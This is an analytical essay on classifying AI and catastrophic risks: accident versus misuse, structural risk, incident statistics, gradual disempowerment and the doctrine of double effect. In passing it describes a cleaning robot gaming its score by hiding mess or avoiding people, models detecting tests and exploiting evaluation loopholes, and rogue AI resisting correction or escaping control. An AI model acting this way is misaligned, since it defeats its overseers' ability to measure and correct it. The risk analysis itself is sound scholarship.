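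A designer who has thought of the vase can subtract points for breaking it, but there may be hundreds of other things to break. One general remedy is to penalise any change from the room's starting state. However, a robot trained this way might also stop people from moving the furniture. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, though "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box.

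These remedies make a machine do what its owner wants, so they would be little use against an owner who orders the robot to smash the vase. This is a reason to split risks into accidents and misuse.

But the cleaning robot is also a counterexample to the claim that accidents do not adapt. If the designers prevent the robot from switching off its vision, it could still raise its score by covering the mess with something opaque, or by hiding when people are around so that they cannot point out new messes. Nobody wants the office to stay dirty, but blocking one trick may lead the robot to another, much as sealing one entrance sent the thief to the other.

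The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. A developer who repairs one loophole at a time may leave others for the model to find. The choice of defence seems to depend on whether something is searching for a way round it, which can happen without anyone wanting harm.

### More than two causes

Later researchers kept accidents and misuse but added other causes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, describes four. The intentional cause is malicious use, such as terrorists creating a deadly pathogen with the help of AI. The accidental cause is poor safety in the organisations that build AI. The environmental cause is a race between companies or armies that rushes them into handing decisions to machines. The internal cause is a "rogue" AI that pursues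 aims its developers did not want it to have.

Neither a race between AI companies nor a rogue AI fits well under accidents or misuse. The companies in a race may all see the danger and wish they could slow down. Other researchers call this structural risk, which comes from incentives and circumstances and would barely change if one company behaved differently. A rogue AI resembles an accident in that its developers did not want the harm, but unlike a faulty valve, it might resist being fixed.

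Each cause also has its own remedies. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest limiting access to the most dangerous systems to prevent malicious use, and using regulation and international cooperation to slow races. They recommend a strong safety culture to guard against accidents, and research on controlling AI to guard against rogue systems.

The causes can combine, though. In one of their examples, a company in a race saves money on information security, its AI leaks, and someone with malicious aims gets hold of it. That disaster would have environmental, accidental and intentional causes, and removing any one might have prevented it. Anyone counting disasters by cause would have to choose one of the three.

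The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society, and include job losses and people's growing dependence on AI for their decisions. Malfunctions are the closest to accidents, and range from a chatbot inventing a fact to an AI system escaping everyone's control.

The invented fact and the escaped system probably need different defences, because the first is an error and the second may be working against the people trying to stop it. Grouping them may still be convenient, since nobody wanted either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates them. Its main groups are misuse, misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and systemic risks, and it discusses accidents elsewhere, together with indifference and races. Google DeepMind's four risk areas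 also separate mistakes from misalignment.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) adds a category for carelessness, "inappropriate deployments", to intentional and unintentional harms. The paper grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 45 AI experts in San Francisco. In an inappropriate deployment, a company releases an immature system or users misunderstand what a system can do. Often someone has failed to find out the system's limits. Nobody is abusing the system in these cases, but calling the harms unintentional would hide the fact that someone should have checked those limits.

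They also warn that a user's intention is often hard to discern and may change, so they suggest considering what the user is able to do as well. That seems sensible for a company deciding whether to answer a question about viruses, since it may be able to judge how much the answer would help the user.

### Counting accidents and misuse

Sorting real events is a harder test of the split than sorting imagined ones. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI and classifies them with a taxonomy developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In July 2026, its page for this taxonomy listed 988 incidents, of which 560 (about 57 per cent) were unintentional, 416 (about 42 per cent) were intentional and 12 were in neither group.

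Few of these incidents were close to catastrophic. The page listed 283 under malicious actors and misuse. Of those, 193 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, 84 involved disinformation or surveillance, and only six involved cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. We can therefore learn very little from the totals about the likely cause of a global catastrophe. They are more useful for testing whether people, or machines, can apply the categories consistently.

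The same taxonomy produces a different split when applied to risks that people have only described. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 such risks from 74 documents in *The AI Risk Repository*. Of those they could classify, 35 per cent were intentional, 35 per cent were unintentional, and the rest were described without making the intention clear. These figures reflect what researchers and officials chose to write about, so they do not measure how often each kind of harm happens.

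The share of reported AI incidents classified as intentional seems to be growing. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker, it rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share involving fraud and manipulation also rose, while the share caused by systems that were not capable or reliable enough fell. Reports about AI that generates images, voices and video have risen sharply since 2022 and now make up around half the total. A plausible explanation for these trends is that generative AI gave scammers a cheap new tool.

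Other explanations are possible, because reporting is voluntary. Journalists may be more likely to cover a faked video of a politician than a hiring program that quietly rejects good applicants, and the applicants may never find out. If people became more willing to report scams, the intentional share would rise even if the number of scams had not changed. The share could also rise because unintentional incidents became rarer. The MIT AI Risk Repository warns of sampling bias and treats the trends as indicative.

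### How reliable are the labels?

A language model assigns the tracker's labels because there are too many reports for people to read. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of how well this works. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports of ten incidents and classified the incidents under five taxonomies, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a single set of labels. The researchers compared the labels from eight language models with this set.

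One of the five taxonomies covers causes, including intention. On this taxonomy, every model matched the agreed labels more often, by a comfortable margin, than the two reviewers had matched each other before their discussion. However, the reviewers' initial agreement was the standard for passing, so the less they agreed, the easier it was for a model to pass.

The result is also weaker evidence of agreement about intention than it seems, because the score for causes combines three judgements about each incident: who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the AI's release. Timing is usually easy to judge. The AI Incident Database lists 958 of its 988 incidents as happening after release, so a reviewer who always gave that answer would match the database 97 per cent of the time. Two reviewers could therefore get a high combined score and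 still often disagree about intention.

The sample of ten incidents is also very small. If a reviewer changed one intention label, agreement on intention would move by ten percentage points. The researchers acknowledge the small sample and plan a larger study, after which they will relabel the whole database with a newer model, so the totals may change. Slattery and colleagues, who developed the taxonomy, say they have not formally tested whether independent users can apply it reliably.

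### Expected or wanted

The definition of "intentional" has a problem that a larger test would not fix. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it comes from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and unintentional if the outcome was unexpected. This rule depends on what people expected, although the labels suggest it depends on what they wanted.

Suppose a delivery company introduces an AI system that plans its drivers' routes. The managers know that the tight schedules will cause a few more road accidents, which they regret, but they want faster deliveries. The accidents are an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so they are intentional under the rule's wording. But the AI Incident Database also describes unintentional risks as "unintended consequences", and nobody at the company intended the accidents, so two careful people who agree on the facts could choose opposite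 labels.

The rule can also misclassify intended harms. If a terrorist's long-shot plot succeeded, the deaths would be unexpected and so, under the rule, unintentional. Presumably nobody would label them that way. But this means people fall back on the ordinary meaning of "intentional" when the rule gives an absurd answer, and different people may do so in different cases.

It is hard to tell how many incidents this affects without rereading the reports. The database has 416 intentional incidents but only 283 under malicious actors and misuse, so at least 133 intentional incidents are listed under other areas. Some may be ordinary misuse under another heading, such as a deliberate lie listed as misinformation. Others may be known side effects, like the delivery company's accidents.

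It is also unclear whose expectations matter. The page lists AI as the main cause of 699 incidents, people as the cause of 281 and something else as the cause of eight. The last two groups total only 289, so AI must be the main cause of at least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents.

It would be better to record knowledge and intention separately, as the three-way sorting does. The delivery company's accidents would then have their own category. Researchers could still add that category to the unintentional total for a two-way comparison, but they cannot separate it from a total that already includes it.

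### "Unintended" and "unanticipated"

Social scientists have confused the same two ideas for much longer. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton published an article on the "unanticipated" consequences of purposive action. By 1949, in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he was writing about "unintended" consequences, and many later writers used the two words interchangeably.

In 2015, Frank de Zwart traced how "unanticipated" and "unintended" came to be used interchangeably. He argued that Merton chose "unanticipated" deliberately, although Merton himself later contributed to the confusion. Once the two words became interchangeable, consequences that people anticipate but do not intend no longer had a name. De Zwart thinks this matters because policymakers foresee more than people assume. The policy paper *Differentiating Unintended Consequences From Unanticipated Ones* (2017) takes up his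 argument that the two kinds of consequences need separate attention.

For example, a government that raises the tax on petrol to reduce pollution probably knows that people in the countryside will suffer most. Ministers may have discussed this at length and decided that cleaner air was worth it. If a newspaper then calls the hardship an unintended consequence, readers may wrongly conclude that ministers forgot about the countryside. In that case, readers who want a different policy would need to change the ministers' priorities, because giving them more information would not help.

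Confusing unintended consequences with unanticipated ones can spoil an argument. *Unintended or Unanticipated Consequences*, an encyclopedia entry, sets out Merton's types of unintended consequence. It then objects that unanticipated consequences cannot explain why a social arrangement exists, because people did not know about them at the time. The objection may hold for consequences that nobody foresaw, but it does not apply to unintended consequences that people foresaw and accepted.

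Amodei and colleagues also use both ideas. In one place they define accidents as "unintended" harmful behaviour, and in another they describe an accident as a system producing "harmful and unexpected results". If a designer knows that her robot breaks vases and sells it anyway, the next broken vase is unintended but expected, so it is an accident only under the first description.

The choice of words also affects whom people blame. In *Unintended by Design*, Parvin and Pollock (2020) argue that people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss ethical and political concerns. When a company calls a harm unintended, it implies bad luck and may never have to say whether it foresaw the harm.

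### The argument over "accident"

The AI researcher David Krueger made a similar complaint about "accident" in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He thought that most existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, which includes the risk of human extinction, is structural, like climate change. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

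In his view, neither word describes such people. "Misuse" suggests a villain who set out to cause a disaster, while "accident" suggests an effect nobody could have predicted and so excuses developers who should have known better. He added that some of them almost certainly did know better.

Several AI safety researchers replied on the forum where he had posted this. John Wentworth said that to him an accident usually means a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", because that is how most industrial accidents happen. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse people, since it suggests the fault lay in the system rather than with any particular person or company.

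Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but he worried that "accident" leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. This seems to be his strongest argument, and it would still apply if people used a different word. Blaming Boeing after a crash does not by itself remove the commercial pressure on the next manufacturer.

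Steven Byrnes defended the distinction between accidents and misuse on the grounds that newcomers need it. He described two disasters in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, kills everyone. The people who switched it on intended this in one case but not in the other. Byrnes said that when he warns about the unintended disaster, people often assume he means the intended one, even after he has corrected them many times. They find it easier to imagine a murderer using a powerful machine than a machine that kills against its makers' wishes.

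Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Byrnes found this use of the word strange. If a man hits a building after driving for 20 seconds with his eyes closed on a dare, we can naturally say he hit it accidentally, although anyone could have foreseen the crash. Likewise, the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame.

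Byrnes seems to be right about English usage, since people often call foreseeable harms accidents. But they also use the word as an excuse, and one commenter noted that road safety experts are moving away from it for this reason. The researchers could have avoided much of the argument by calling the case that worried Krueger "foreseen but unintended". Krueger suggested that "unintentional" would usually be a better word than "accident", and explained that he objected mainly to treating accidents and misuse as the only two options.

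Byrnes came to agree with Krueger on that point. He imagined two countries that each use AGI to try to win a war, with everyone dying in the crossfire. Each AGI does what its designers wanted, so the deaths are not an accident in Byrnes's sense. He was also reluctant to call them misuse, because neither country has to be a villain. Another commenter compared AI with guns. Better safety rules can prevent an actor from picking up a real gun instead of a prop, laws and security can prevent a school shooting, and better international relations can prevent a war. The commenter concluded that accidents and misuse are still useful categories for choosing remedies, as long as nobody thinks they cover everything. Krueger replied that AI is very different from guns.

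Rob Bensinger had a different objection to names that assign blame. Another commenter had proposed "recklessness" for disasters caused by AI that its developers cannot control. Bensinger expected that developers would not feel reckless and would conclude that the warning was meant for someone else. He thought it better to study the AI than to argue about its developers' psychology. He objected to "accident" because it sounds minor, since people also use it for a broken plate.

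Bensinger also considered someone who tries to become a dictator with the help of AGI but loses control of it. Bensinger would call the resulting disaster an accident, because the person's goal hardly matters if they could not achieve it. This label makes sense for studying how the AI failed. It is less helpful for prevention, since better methods of controlling AI would have averted the accident but might also have let the person become a dictator.

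## Looking at incentives and weak points instead of intentions

Krueger disliked the word "accident" partly because it draws attention away from the incentives that lead people to take risks. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) had already made a broader version of this complaint. It argues that "accident" and "misuse" both describe only the last step in the chain of causes that leads to a harm, when either a machine behaves in a way its makers did not intend or a person uses it badly. Governments that think in these terms tend to write ethical guidelines, restrict obviously dangerous technology and punish offenders. They may miss easier ways to intervene earlier in the chain.

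Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend also looking at structure, which to social scientists means the circumstances and incentives that people act under. They assume that in many situations the risk would be about the same even if any one person had behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche that any of a hundred skiers might set off, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep.

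### Timetables, brakes and trading programs

One of their examples is the outbreak of the First World War. By one prominent account, Europe's railways made the war both more likely and larger. Armies travelled by train on interlocking timetables, so a government that feared an attack had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as their planners intended. Historians still disagree about how much the timetables mattered, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

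AI might weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easy to find an enemy's missiles and submarines, even a country that only wanted to defend itself might feel it had to strike first in a crisis, starting a war that might not involve any AI weapons.

Incentives can also cause failures that look technical. In early 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

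More or better engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the career and market pressures had to change too. Within a country, legislatures and courts can set safety rules that apply to every company, so that a careful one does not fall behind. Countries have no such authority above them. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, expected the United States to build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. Treaties sometimes help, as the Montreal Protocol did with chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

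The Uber crash is an awkward example of structural risk, though. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines structural risks as harms that a change in one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. Leaving one brake switched on would probably have prevented this crash. The general risk of such crashes looks more structural, because managers might have overruled an engineer who insisted on keeping the brake, and another company in a hurry might also have switched it off. Whether a harm counts as structural therefore depends partly on how broadly we describe it.

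The 2010 flash crash on the US stock market, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted, seems to fit the definition better. Each program could have worked as its designers intended while the programs' reactions to one another drove prices down. A firm that tested only its own program would have had little chance of discovering this. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a study of much smaller "mini flash crashes", which found that a single large order dominated most of them, so a change in one trader's behaviour might have prevented those.

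Competition worries many people who study AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the views of 272 experts. One revised their scores after concluding that companies cutting corners on safety could cause quite severe harms. Another thought industry could easily do things to reduce competitive pressure. These individual comments help explain how the argument persuades people, but they are weak evidence of how often it is true.

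Pressure can also build slowly inside an organisation. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI companies may drift towards failure without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety process. "Normalisation of deviance" means people come to accept departures from a rule because nothing has gone wrong so far. For example, if staff relax the standard for passing a safety test a little each year, the company can record a pass every time while its products become more dangerous.

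### Losing influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) applies structural reasoning to the future of humanity. It argues that people could lose control of AI through a long series of ordinary decisions, without the sudden takeover or hidden plot found in most stories about losing control.

Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work. Workers have received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because a long chain of people earn their living by supplying it, and because she earns money herself.

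If AI can do most work better and more cheaply than people, this arrangement weakens. As in Critch and Russell's story of automated companies, firms that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. Strikes matter less when employers don't need the strikers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Problems in one area also make the others harder to fix, because companies that grew rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence the politicians and voters who might have protected those workers.

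People might stay well off for a long time while losing their influence over what the economy produces. In a worse version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people cannot afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction even if each AI system does what its designers want. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

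People can lose power without anyone wanting them to. A manager replaces her accounts department to cut costs, and if she refused, a rival would probably still replace its own.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out too much of how societies behave. He says it includes feedback that makes the decline worse but not feedback that would slow it, such as protest movements and political conflict. People respond to what they think is coming, so the expectation of very powerful AI might cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

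Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why resistance might fail, but it is harder to show that it will. Timing matters a great deal, because a general strike is a serious threat only while the economy needs workers. If people resist early, the steady decline looks less likely, although the conflict Jedlička expects could also be dangerous.

### Do commons and conflict risks already cover this?

Supporters of the three-way sorting can reply that it already allows for incentives. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that commons risks involve a failure to coordinate, as wars often do. On their grid, the First World War would be a conflict, and gradual disempowerment would be a commons risk if people understood the danger and still could not agree to stop. They also discuss "risk factors", conditions such as bad global governance that weaken society's defences against many dangers.

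This reply works well when people know what their actions add up to. When nobody knows, the harm still fits in the grid, as a latent risk if many people cause it and an unseen risk if only a few do. In that case, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would recommend sound risk management and a search for unknown dangers. Once someone finds the danger, it can move to the grid's category of commons risk, and governments can try to negotiate.

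However, incentives also affect whether anyone looks for unforeseen harms. A trading firm that paid to study the whole market would bear the full cost but share the benefit with its rivals. Some structural measures work before anyone understands the danger; for example, a stock exchange can pause trading whenever prices fall very fast, whatever the reason.

The reply is weaker when there are only a few rivals, because the grid is based on the number of people involved, and tens of thousands still count as "few". Suppose five AI companies, each with a few thousand employees, know that their work is dangerous and would prefer to slow down together. By headcount this is an accident risk, for which the main advice is better safeguards. But the companies' main difficulty is that none wants to slow down alone. It might be better to count independent decision-makers, since five companies have to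 reach an agreement, while an army of a million soldiers can follow one order.

Some supporters of the structural view would not want a separate category for structural risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, describes structure as a perspective for looking at any risk. On this view it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, because an accident or an attack can have structural causes too. In the post's example, the Uber crash, the engineers were under pressure but also showed some incompetence.

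In a later comment, the post's author went further and called much of this terminology unnecessary. Things go wrong because of bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often a "complicated mixture of all three". One could label each case by what mostly caused it, but the author thought it was unclear what "mostly" would mean.

That seems right about the labels, but the Uber engineers' knowledge and incentives are separate facts, and both are worth recording. They presumably knew that switching off a brake was dangerous, they did not want anyone to die, and they were afraid for their jobs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses this approach, treating intent as one of seven dimensions, alongside others such as whether one agent or several cause the harm and whether the harm follows a simple path or emerges from feedback in a complex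 system.

On Chin's dimensions, gradual loss of control is both unintentional and multi-agent. Chin lists measures for each property, such as checking customers to prevent intentional harm and mapping how agents interact when there are several. The disadvantage is complexity, since six of the dimensions have two values and one has three, which allows 192 combinations. The 2020 paper has only seven classes of origin, the six on the grid and natural risk.

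### Asking what breaks

Looking at incentives still means looking at people. Another group of researchers focuses instead on what fails and how damage spreads, because the same weak point can matter in an attack, an accident or a volcanic eruption.

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes each catastrophe in three parts: the critical system that breaks, how the damage spreads around the world, and how people failed to prevent or limit it. A critical system is one that humanity needs in order to survive in its present form. If an asteroid hits the Earth, for instance, the critical system may be the food supply, the damage spreads as dust in the atmosphere, and the failure is that nobody could deflect the asteroid.

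Looking at weak points can reveal remedies shared by risks that sorting by origin would separate. An asteroid, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and ruin harvests. Food produced without sunlight would help after any of them, even if nobody found out whether the war began by mistake. Avin and colleagues accept that such food is not a substitute for disarmament or deflecting asteroids, but think it may deserve more attention than it gets when researchers study each danger separately.

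The third part returns to people. Its list of failures includes individuals misjudging risks, institutions having bad incentives and countries being unable to cooperate. Its examples include the Fukushima nuclear disaster, because the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it.

Avin and colleagues sorted eight scenarios by critical system and means of spread, but did not extend their table to failures of prevention. They explain that doing so would split each scenario into many finer ones. A pandemic might follow from too little monitoring of animal diseases or from a laboratory leak, and either pandemic could affect the same systems and spread in the same way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend their own grid with a related point, that natural and engineered pandemics may need different policies even when they are otherwise alike. The part of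 the table that Avin and colleagues left out is probably the most useful for prevention.

Designers can sometimes remove a weak point altogether. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from industrial disasters, argues that removing a weak point is better than adding controls around it, and that AI developers pay too little attention to this option. For example, researchers who study a harmless relative of a deadly virus don't have to worry about the deadly one escaping or being stolen.

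### Vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, borrow a formula from disaster research:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an outside danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the contact between hazard and vulnerability, such as a city in an earthquake zone. A strong earthquake in an empty desert threatens nobody, because the exposure is zero.

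Liu and colleagues think researchers on human extinction focus too much on spectacular hazards. A fragile civilisation might also collapse slowly after a series of small shocks, which they call a "boring apocalypse". If most of the world relied on a few staple crops, a crop disease that a more varied food system could survive might start such a collapse. Governments could reduce this danger by diversifying farming, without having to predict which disease would come.

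Intentions also matter in this scheme, because Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by why people have them. Some come from being human, like our need for air. Others come from omission, such as failing to build an asteroid defence, or from negligence, which they define as acting without enough care to prevent foreseeable harm. The last group is intentional. For example, states keep nuclear forces ready to launch as soon as a warning arrives, because a weapon that could never go off would not deter anyone.

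But a government that keeps its missiles on alert accepts some risk of accidental war in return for a stronger deterrent, so if a false alarm started a war, the deaths would be foreseen but unintended. Liu and colleagues also put New Orleans under intentional exposure. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions rebuilding the city, although it knew the site would remain unsafe. They say some exposures exist "intentionally, or at least knowingly or recklessly", which combines states of mind that the three-way sorting separates.

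### Are any disasters natural?

Many disaster researchers would go further and reject the idea of a natural disaster. An earthquake is natural, but how many people it kills depends on where they live and how they build. Poor people often suffer most because they cannot afford safer land or stronger houses. *On extinction risk, commons risk, and "natural" disasters* uses this argument against the 2020 paper's separate class for natural risks, although it praises the class for commons risks. It traces the argument to a 1976 article by O'Keefe and co-authors, and notes that the UN's disaster office phased out the term "natural disaster" in 2018.

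In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a report for the same UN office, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) also say that human choices drive risk. They asked experts which of 302 known hazards could grow into a global catastrophe and identified ten, including volcanic gases, deadly pandemics and armed conflict. They recommend looking for "circuit-breakers", actions that could stop the damage from growing.

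The objection seems convincing for floods and most earthquakes, but less so for the largest hazards. If an asteroid ten kilometres across hit the Earth, better housing would save few people. Liu and colleagues accept that vulnerability and exposure matter little for some extreme hazards. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do treat natural risks as open to human influence, since they recommend secure food supplies and shelters at the later stages of defence. The objection applies mostly to their advice on preventing natural catastrophes, which focuses on the hazards themselves.

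Looking at incentives and weak points may even let us sort more harms by knowledge and intention. Deaths in a flood are foreseen but unintended if a council allowed houses on land that it knew would flood, and unforeseen if nobody had ever mapped the flood plain. Calling the whole event natural would hide this difference.

### A vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares possible inventions to balls in an urn. Most balls drawn so far are white, or beneficial, and some are grey, or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that the urn contains at least one, and that drawing it would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world had much stronger policing or global government than it has now. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the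 death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

He describes four ways in which this could happen.

| Bostrom's type | His example | Closest class on the grid | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Mass destruction becomes easy | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Malicious risk | Very many small groups may act separately |
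| 2a: Powerful actors gain by destroying | Whichever country launches its missiles first survives | Conflict risk | Also covers accidents that rivalry pushes people to risk |
| 2b: Many people gain from small harms | Global warming is several times worse | Commons risk | People need not know about the harm |
| 0: A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment destroys the Earth | Unseen risk | People may have considered the danger and dismissed it |

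Type 2b covers the case in which nobody knows the combined effect, because it is defined by incentives alone. Bostrom imagines greenhouse gases building up with no visible harm until temperatures suddenly jump. On the grid this would start as a latent risk and might become a commons risk later, but it would be Type 2b throughout.

The line between Types 0 and 2a is subtler. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. But such calculations can be wrong. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test to release about 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

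Suppose the 1942 calculations had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ruling it out would have taken ten more years. The American scientists might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom would class a resulting disaster as Type 2a, because rivalry led them to take the risk. His Type 0 covers bad luck, when people would have taken the risk even if they had all been cooperating. In the three-way sorting, a disaster from a known 1 per cent risk would be foreseen but unintended in both cases.

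These distinctions lead to different remedies. More caution can help with Type 0 but does little for the rest. A single careful country may not stop an arms race, and a single careful driver hardly affects the climate. Bostrom thinks the two kinds of Type 2 would require global institutions that could reliably make countries cooperate, and Type 1 would require policing good enough to stop almost anyone who prepared an attack.

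He expects little from changing people's motives in Type 1, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a new weapon would devastate civilisation if enough people used it, that the number needed is somewhere between 1 and 1,000, and that each tenfold range is equally likely. If N people are willing to use it, where N is also between 1 and 1,000, the chance that they are enough is

chance = log₁₀(N) ÷ 3

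With 1,000 willing people, the chance is 1. If a campaign against extremism halves their number, the chance falls only to about 0.9. Bostrom similarly guesses that halving the number of such people would cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent. This is a problem for Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, whose main advice on malicious risks is to combat extremism. Preventing people from getting the weapon might reduce the risk more.

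Motives matter more when only a few people have the dangerous tools. Bostrom suggests background checks in some biological laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and limiting DNA manufacture to a few closely monitored companies. His more general remedy for Type 1 could require constant surveillance of everyone. He says he barely discusses the disadvantages, which any full judgement would have to include. They are considerable, since a government could use the same system to crush its opponents.

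### One pandemic, sorted five ways

Suppose two laboratories are competing for the same grant. Both alter an influenza virus to study how it spreads, and both know that an escape could start a pandemic. One puts off replacing its air filters to publish first. A filter fails, a technician catches the virus, and within weeks airline passengers have carried it to every continent. Countries with few hospitals suffer the most deaths.

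| Approach | How it describes the pandemic | Measures it points to | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, by origin | Accident risk | Better filters, strict routines, insurance | The competition for the grant |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Pressure to publish first led to the leak | Safety rules for all laboratories, grants that do not reward haste | A thief, or a fault that has nothing to do with competition |
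| Avin and colleagues | Bodies and health services fail, the virus spreads by air travel, and maintenance and inspection were poor | Inspections, early detection, less contact between people | The cause of the leak, if the failures of prevention are left out |
| Liu and colleagues | A virus meets weak health services through a connected world | More hospitals, stocks of vaccine, laboratories far from cities | How to keep the virus in the laboratory |
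| Bostrom | Perhaps Type 2a, if rivalry made the work hard to give up | An enforceable agreement between rivals, fewer laboratories with access | Pandemics too small to devastate civilisation |

A new filter would have been the cheapest way to prevent this leak. The laboratory knew that, but put off replacing the old one because it was afraid of losing the grant. If the funder had required every applicant to replace its filters on time, neither laboratory would have gained by waiting. The structural approach therefore explains why the laboratory hadn't taken the obvious measure against accidents, but whoever writes the rule still has to know that filters matter.

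Bostrom's threshold makes his scheme hard to apply here. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 killed around 0.1 per cent of the world's population, so a pandemic would have to kill about 150 times that share to reach his threshold of 15 per cent. The leak might also be Type 0 if both laboratories would have done the work even without a rival. To choose between the types, an investigator would have to find out what the scientists would have done in different circumstances, which may be harder than finding out what they knew.

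If the technician had carried the virus out on purpose, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would classify the case as a malicious risk instead of an accident, which at least gives the laboratory a reason to consider its staff's motives as well as its equipment. The hospitals and vaccines that Liu and colleagues favour would save about as many lives as in an accident, unless he had also chosen where to release the virus to overwhelm them.

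## Is foreseeing a harm different from intending it?

Researchers who foresee that their work could start a pandemic, but don't intend it to, can cause the same deaths as a technician who starts one deliberately. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether this difference matters, but mostly about whether it matters morally. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues need the distinction for prevention, and it could matter for prevention but not morally, or morally but not for prevention.

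### The doctrine of double effect

The best-known defence of the difference is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of doing good, even when causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker if he aims to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

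Later Catholic writers turned the idea into a list of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, someone who foresees that an action will have both a good and a bad effect may go ahead if:

- the action is good, or at least neutral, in itself;
- he intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one;
- he has a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

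Philosophers usually test the doctrine by comparing two bomber pilots. In Michael Bratman's version, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces, Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will terrify the population and weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried about this a lot, but decided that destroying the plant outweighs their deaths. Both raids do equal damage to the enemy's war effort.

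Terror Bomber fails the second and third conditions because he intends the deaths as a means of weakening the enemy. Strategic Bomber passes both, so whether he may bomb the plant depends on whether his reason is serious enough, which it would not be if the plant made only bootlaces.

The doctrine therefore doesn't excuse a harm just because nobody intended it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a doctor could not justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying he only wanted to relieve the pain. Michael Walzer, who writes on the ethics of war, adds that people who foresee a harmful side effect must accept some risk or burden themselves to reduce it.

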